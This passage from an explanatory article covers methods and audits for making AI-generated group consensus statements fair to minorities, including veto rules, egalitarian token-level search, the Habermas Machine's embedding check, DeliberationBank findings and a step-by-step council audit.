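Asking a language model to write a common-ground statement directly was less reliable than using the veto rule. When a GPT model was given descriptions of the 20 sampled voters, its statements on abortion averaged 0.003 for a mixed population but 0.107 for a population of conservatives. The veto rule stayed near 0.001 for both. A model may predict reasonably well what suits the general public but still misjudge a particular group.

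A weakness of the veto is that it depends on what the generator tends to write. If 99% of the candidates are neutral and 1% insult a minority, any group larger than 1% of the population can block the insults. But if 80% of the candidates insulted the minority, a group making up 30% of the population might be unable to block any of them, because only 20% of the candidates would be acceptable. Chooi and colleagues suggest having the model write each candidate from the perspective of a randomly chosen member of the population.

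### Fairness while the text is being written

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* applies fairness rules while a language model writes the statement. To estimate how much a person would like a text, it prompts a model with that person's opinion and uses the probability the model assigns to the text. It offers one method that produces a probability distribution over texts and another that produces a single text.

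The lottery is fair in the sense of the *ex-ante core*. "Ex ante" means before the draw. Let U<sub>i</sub>(p) be person i's average liking for the texts that lottery p might produce. The lottery p is in the core if there is no group S and other lottery q for which

$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,U_i(q) \geq U_i(p) \quad \text{for everyone in } S$$

with a strict gain for at least one member. Roughly, no group could do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and spending it as it liked.

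Suppose three people value text A at 1 and text B at 0, and two people value them the other way round. If the lottery always picks A, the two get nothing, but their 40% share of the probability would be worth 0.4 to each of them if they assigned it to B. The lottery is therefore outside the core. The paper's method maximises the product of everyone's average liking, which here gives A a 60% chance and B a 40% chance. Neither group could then do better by using its own share, although the draw still leaves one group with a text it doesn't want.

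For a single text, the paper applies the lowest-score rule from the previous section, under the name *egalitarian welfare*:

$$\mathrm{EW}(X) = \min_i \sum_t \log \pi_i(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

The sum adds the log probabilities that person i's prompted model gives to each token. If one text scores −10 and −30 with two people and another scores −22 and −23, the rule picks the second because its lowest score, −23, is higher than the first's, −30. A search program keeps several partial texts at each step and extends the ones that look best for the worst-served person.

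On three questions from the Habermas Machine data, this search's average perplexity for the worst-served person was 2.9. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model, so lower is better. The average was 6.4 for the best of four ordinary samples and 15.7 for the Habermas Machine's own statement. The comparison is biased towards the search, because the same Llama model wrote the text, guided the search and measured the result, while a different model wrote the Habermas Machine's statement.

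The bigger assumption is that a text's probability measures a person's approval. Prompted models do respond to content in simple cases. When a person's profile said "morning", replacing "spaghetti" with "pancakes" changed the probability mainly at that word. But a sentence can also be probable because it is fluent or commonplace. The paper describes the correlation between these probabilities and real people's ratings as "somewhat low", even when the model is given their full opinions. The paper also proves nothing about whether a single text is fair, and its guarantee for lotteries covers only the texts the program considers.

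### Predictions that work better for some people

| Property | Whom it protects | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced justified representation | Like-minded groups large enough to deserve a statement | Correct predicted ratings, and the best possible statement for a group |
| Proportional veto core | Any group, in proportion to its size | Correct rankings and a reasonably fair generator |
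| Ex-ante core | Any group, before the draw | Probabilities that match people's approval |
| Egalitarian welfare | The worst-served person | The same, with scores that are comparable between people |

All four depend on knowing what people want. If a model wrongly predicts the preferences of the three supporters of votes at 16, a method can protect those predicted preferences instead of their real ones. People can avoid this by ranking the statements themselves, but thousands of statements are too many to rank.

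In their 2026 paper on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues compare a model that predicts some people's rankings poorly to an election in which some voters have a confusing ballot. They want the predictions to be equally accurate for everyone and to meet a minimum standard. People who write in non-standard English are at particular risk of inaccurate predictions, and people over 65 were under-represented in the Habermas Machine's training data. The paper suggests showing people their predicted rankings so they can correct them, and asking for more detail when a prediction is uncertain.

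An overall accuracy figure can hide a gap between groups. A system that orders 90% of pairs correctly for seven opponents and 60% for three supporters is 81% accurate overall. To find such a gap, an organiser can ask members of each group to rank a few statements, then compare their rankings with the system's predictions.

Ordinary reward models are further from this standard because they give one score for everybody. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that training on pooled comparisons treats disagreement as noise. Under ideal conditions, the trained model ranks texts in the same order as a Borda count, which gives a statement one point each time a person ranks it above another. Adding a near-copy of a statement can change the winner. In the five-person example, A gets 6 points, C gets 5 and B gets 4. If the generator adds a slightly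 worse copy of C, which everyone ranks just below the original, C gets 10 points and A gets 9, so C wins. Predicting each person's ranking separately, as the Habermas Machine does, at least keeps the disagreement visible until the selection rule resolves it.

### The Habermas Machine's embedding check

Auditing the finished text can catch failures that a guarantee's assumptions exclude. Tessler and colleagues audited the Habermas Machine in their 2024 experiments by measuring where each group statement fell between the majority and minority views.

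They used an *embedding*, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, they drew a line from the embedding of the "agree" position to that of the "disagree" position and measured how far along it each opinion and group statement fell. The positions of people's opinions had a correlation of 0.64 with their ratings, so the line captured much of what they thought, but far from all of it.

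A regression then estimated the minority's weight, w, from

$$\text{statement} = w \times \text{minority opinions} + (1-w) \times \text{majority opinions}$$

If the majority's opinions average 0 on the line and the minority's average 1, a statement at 0.29 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight in the first statements was also 0.29. After the critiques, their weight rose to 0.36. According to the researchers, the first statement leans towards the majority, so the minority objects, and the revision then moves towards the minority.

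By this measure, the first statements gave each side influence in proportion to its size, and the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more. On balance, people's own views moved towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. The researchers found no sign that people moved towards the majority merely because they had read more statements on its side.

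These weights are averages, so a particular minority may have had far less influence. The line also measures only which side a text takes, so a vague sentence such as "there are good points on both sides" could land in the middle without giving anyone's reasons. The outside raters in the same study saw no difference in whether the machine's and the human mediators' statements included the minority view. Tessler and colleagues (2026) call the measure imperfect because common ground often contains new ideas that don't lie between the original opinions.

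### DeliberationBank

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations? (2025)* checks whether summaries cover individual opinions. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, began with 3,000 opinions from people in the US, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tariffs, health care and tipping. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of different-sized sets of these opinions.

The researchers then recruited 4,500 other people, six for each summary. Each person wrote an opinion on the question and rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. Each person also compared it with a second summary.

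The researchers used 3,600 of these annotations to train an automatic judge. Given a question, one person's opinion and a summary, it predicts the four ratings. On the other 900 annotations, its predictions correlated with people's ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trained judge took about 0.03 seconds per item, while most of the language models took more than 8 seconds. A correlation of 0.48 is moderate, so the judge is better suited to comparing averages over many opinions than to deciding whether a summary represents one person.

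The researchers used it to score summaries by 18 models. Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.62 for GPT-5 mini. All 18 models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the patterns they shared. Scores improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100 and then levelled off.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented the self-described minority less well than other respondents. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. For comparison, the best and worst models differed by 0.05 to 0.1 in how well they represented opinions.

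A second definition of a minority used a program to find opinions whose embeddings were unusual among those of people on the same side or topic, rather than relying on what people thought of themselves. Summaries also represented these opinions less well, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The average gap across all ten original questions was 0.036. Randomly drawn groups of the same size had a gap of about 0.001, so the size of the minority groups doesn't explain the result.

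Fewer than 10% of the people who were in a minority by either definition were in a minority by both. One self-described minority member was unsure what tariffs would do, which is not a rare view. One of the unusual opinions came from someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha. An audit that uses only one definition can therefore fail to protect most of the people who are in a minority by the other.

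Comparing minorities with random groups can't rule out a fault in the judge. If the judge gives low scores to unusual or hesitant writing regardless of the summary, minorities would show a gap even when the summary is fair. The judge is a prediction model too, so it needs the same check for equal accuracy as the models it audits. A gap can also be reasonable. Most people wouldn't expect a one-page summary of 1,000 opinions to mention kombucha, but they might expect it to mention a reason shared by 80 of those opinions.

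### Why the two audits may differ

The Habermas Machine's check found no shortfall for minorities, while DeliberationBank found one for every model. Several differences between the studies may explain this:

- The Habermas Machine had training for the task, a simulated election and a round of critiques. The DeliberationBank models simply summarised what they received.
- The Habermas Machine's groups had about five people, so a single dissenter was 20% of the group. The DeliberationBank summaries in the minority study covered 1,000 opinions, where a rare view is easy to drop.
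- In the Habermas Machine study, the minority was the smaller side of a question. Someone on the larger side with an unusual reason counted as part of the majority, while DeliberationBank's program could count that person as a minority.
- The embedding check measured where the statement stood between two sides. DeliberationBank measured how well the summary captured each opinion.

The last difference means both results could be true of the same text. A statement that gives a 29% minority a weight of 0.29 is still closer to the majority, so it will probably represent each member of the minority less well. It would pass a test of proportional influence but fail a test of equal coverage. Neither study applied the other's measure to its own texts, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the systems and how much from the measures.

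### When the contributors are not typical

A statement can treat every contributor fairly and still misrepresent a town if the contributors are not typical of it. In *Mitigating Voter Attribute Bias for Fair Opinion Aggregation*, Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023) try to estimate the result a balanced group would have given. They express that result as the share of people who hold each opinion, because a single winning label would hide the disagreement.

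The simplest correction is to weight each person by

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{group's share of the target population}}{\text{group's share of the contributors}}$$

Suppose half of a town's adults are under 40 and half are over, but 80 of 100 contributors are over 40. If 30% of the older contributors and 70% of the younger ones support letting people vote at 16, unweighted support is 38%. To match the town's age split, each older contributor gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each younger one gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. Weighted support is then 50%.

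The correction makes the estimate less stable because each of the 20 younger people now counts four times as much as an older one. By a standard formula, the 100 weighted answers are about as informative as 64 equally weighted ones. Weighting also assumes that the younger people who took part resemble those who didn't, and it can't recover the views of a group with no contributors.

Ueda and colleagues compared weighted majority voting with more elaborate methods on artificial and partly artificial data. When each person had answered many questions, the best method processed each group separately, using a model that estimates how each person tends to answer. When answers were sparse, weighted majority voting did better because there wasn't enough data to estimate those tendencies. Most town consultations ask each person only a few questions, so weighted voting is probably the better choice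 for them. But the study balanced only one attribute with two values at a time, and an organiser may need to consider age, income and neighbourhood together.

Weights are harder to apply to text than to votes, because there is no obvious way for a model to count one paragraph 2.5 times. An organiser can instead give the model a balanced subset of the opinions, or apply the weights when using people's rankings to choose between candidate statements. In the Habermas Machine experiments, Tessler and colleagues found similar results after weighting their volunteers to correct for demographic imbalances. That suggests the method works for a broader public, but it doesn't show that a statement from a particular unbalanced group would suit people who weren't in the group.

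### An audit that a reader could run

Suppose a council has collected 40 opinions on giving 16-year-olds the vote, 30 against and 10 in favour, and a model has combined them into a group statement. The council can check in five steps whether the statement is fair.

1. *Define the groups before reading the statement.* Otherwise it is easy to choose groups that make the statement look good or bad. Two definitions are better than one, for instance the side people take and whether they consider their own view unusual. The council should also decide which meaning of fairness it cares about and how large a gap would be unacceptable.

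2. *Score how well the statement covers each opinion.* Two people who don't know which group an opinion belongs to can give it 0 if its position is missing, 1 if the position is there, and 2 if the main reason is there too. The gap is the average score of everyone else minus the average score of the group. If opponents average 1.5 and supporters 0.9, the gap is 0.6. A language model can do the scoring for a larger set, provided that people check a sample from every group.

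3. *Compare the gap with random groups.* A program can pick 10 of the 40 opinions at random, calculate the gap again and repeat this 1,000 times. If only 10 of the random groups have a gap of 0.6 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

4. *Swap and remove opinions.* The council can generate statements from nine opponents and three supporters, and then from three opponents and nine supporters. If the statements lean towards "no" both times, the model is probably adding a preference of its own. It can also leave out all ten supporters at once, since several may have made the same point, and see whether their reasons disappear. Samples vary, so each version needs several runs.

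5. *Ask the people concerned.* Each contributor can say whether the statement includes their position, whether it gives their main reason, and whether they accept it as a description of the group's views. These questions need separate answers, since somebody may accept a statement that omits their reason. The council should report the answers for each group along with the lowest ratings, because 30 satisfied opponents can hide 10 dissatisfied supporters in an average. It can also ask people from the same groups who didn't contribute, which tests whether the statement works beyond the original 40.

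If the statement fails the audit, the council can send the objections back to the model as critiques. In the Habermas Machine experiments, this gave the minority more weight. The council should then repeat the audit with the same groups and the same limit on the gap.
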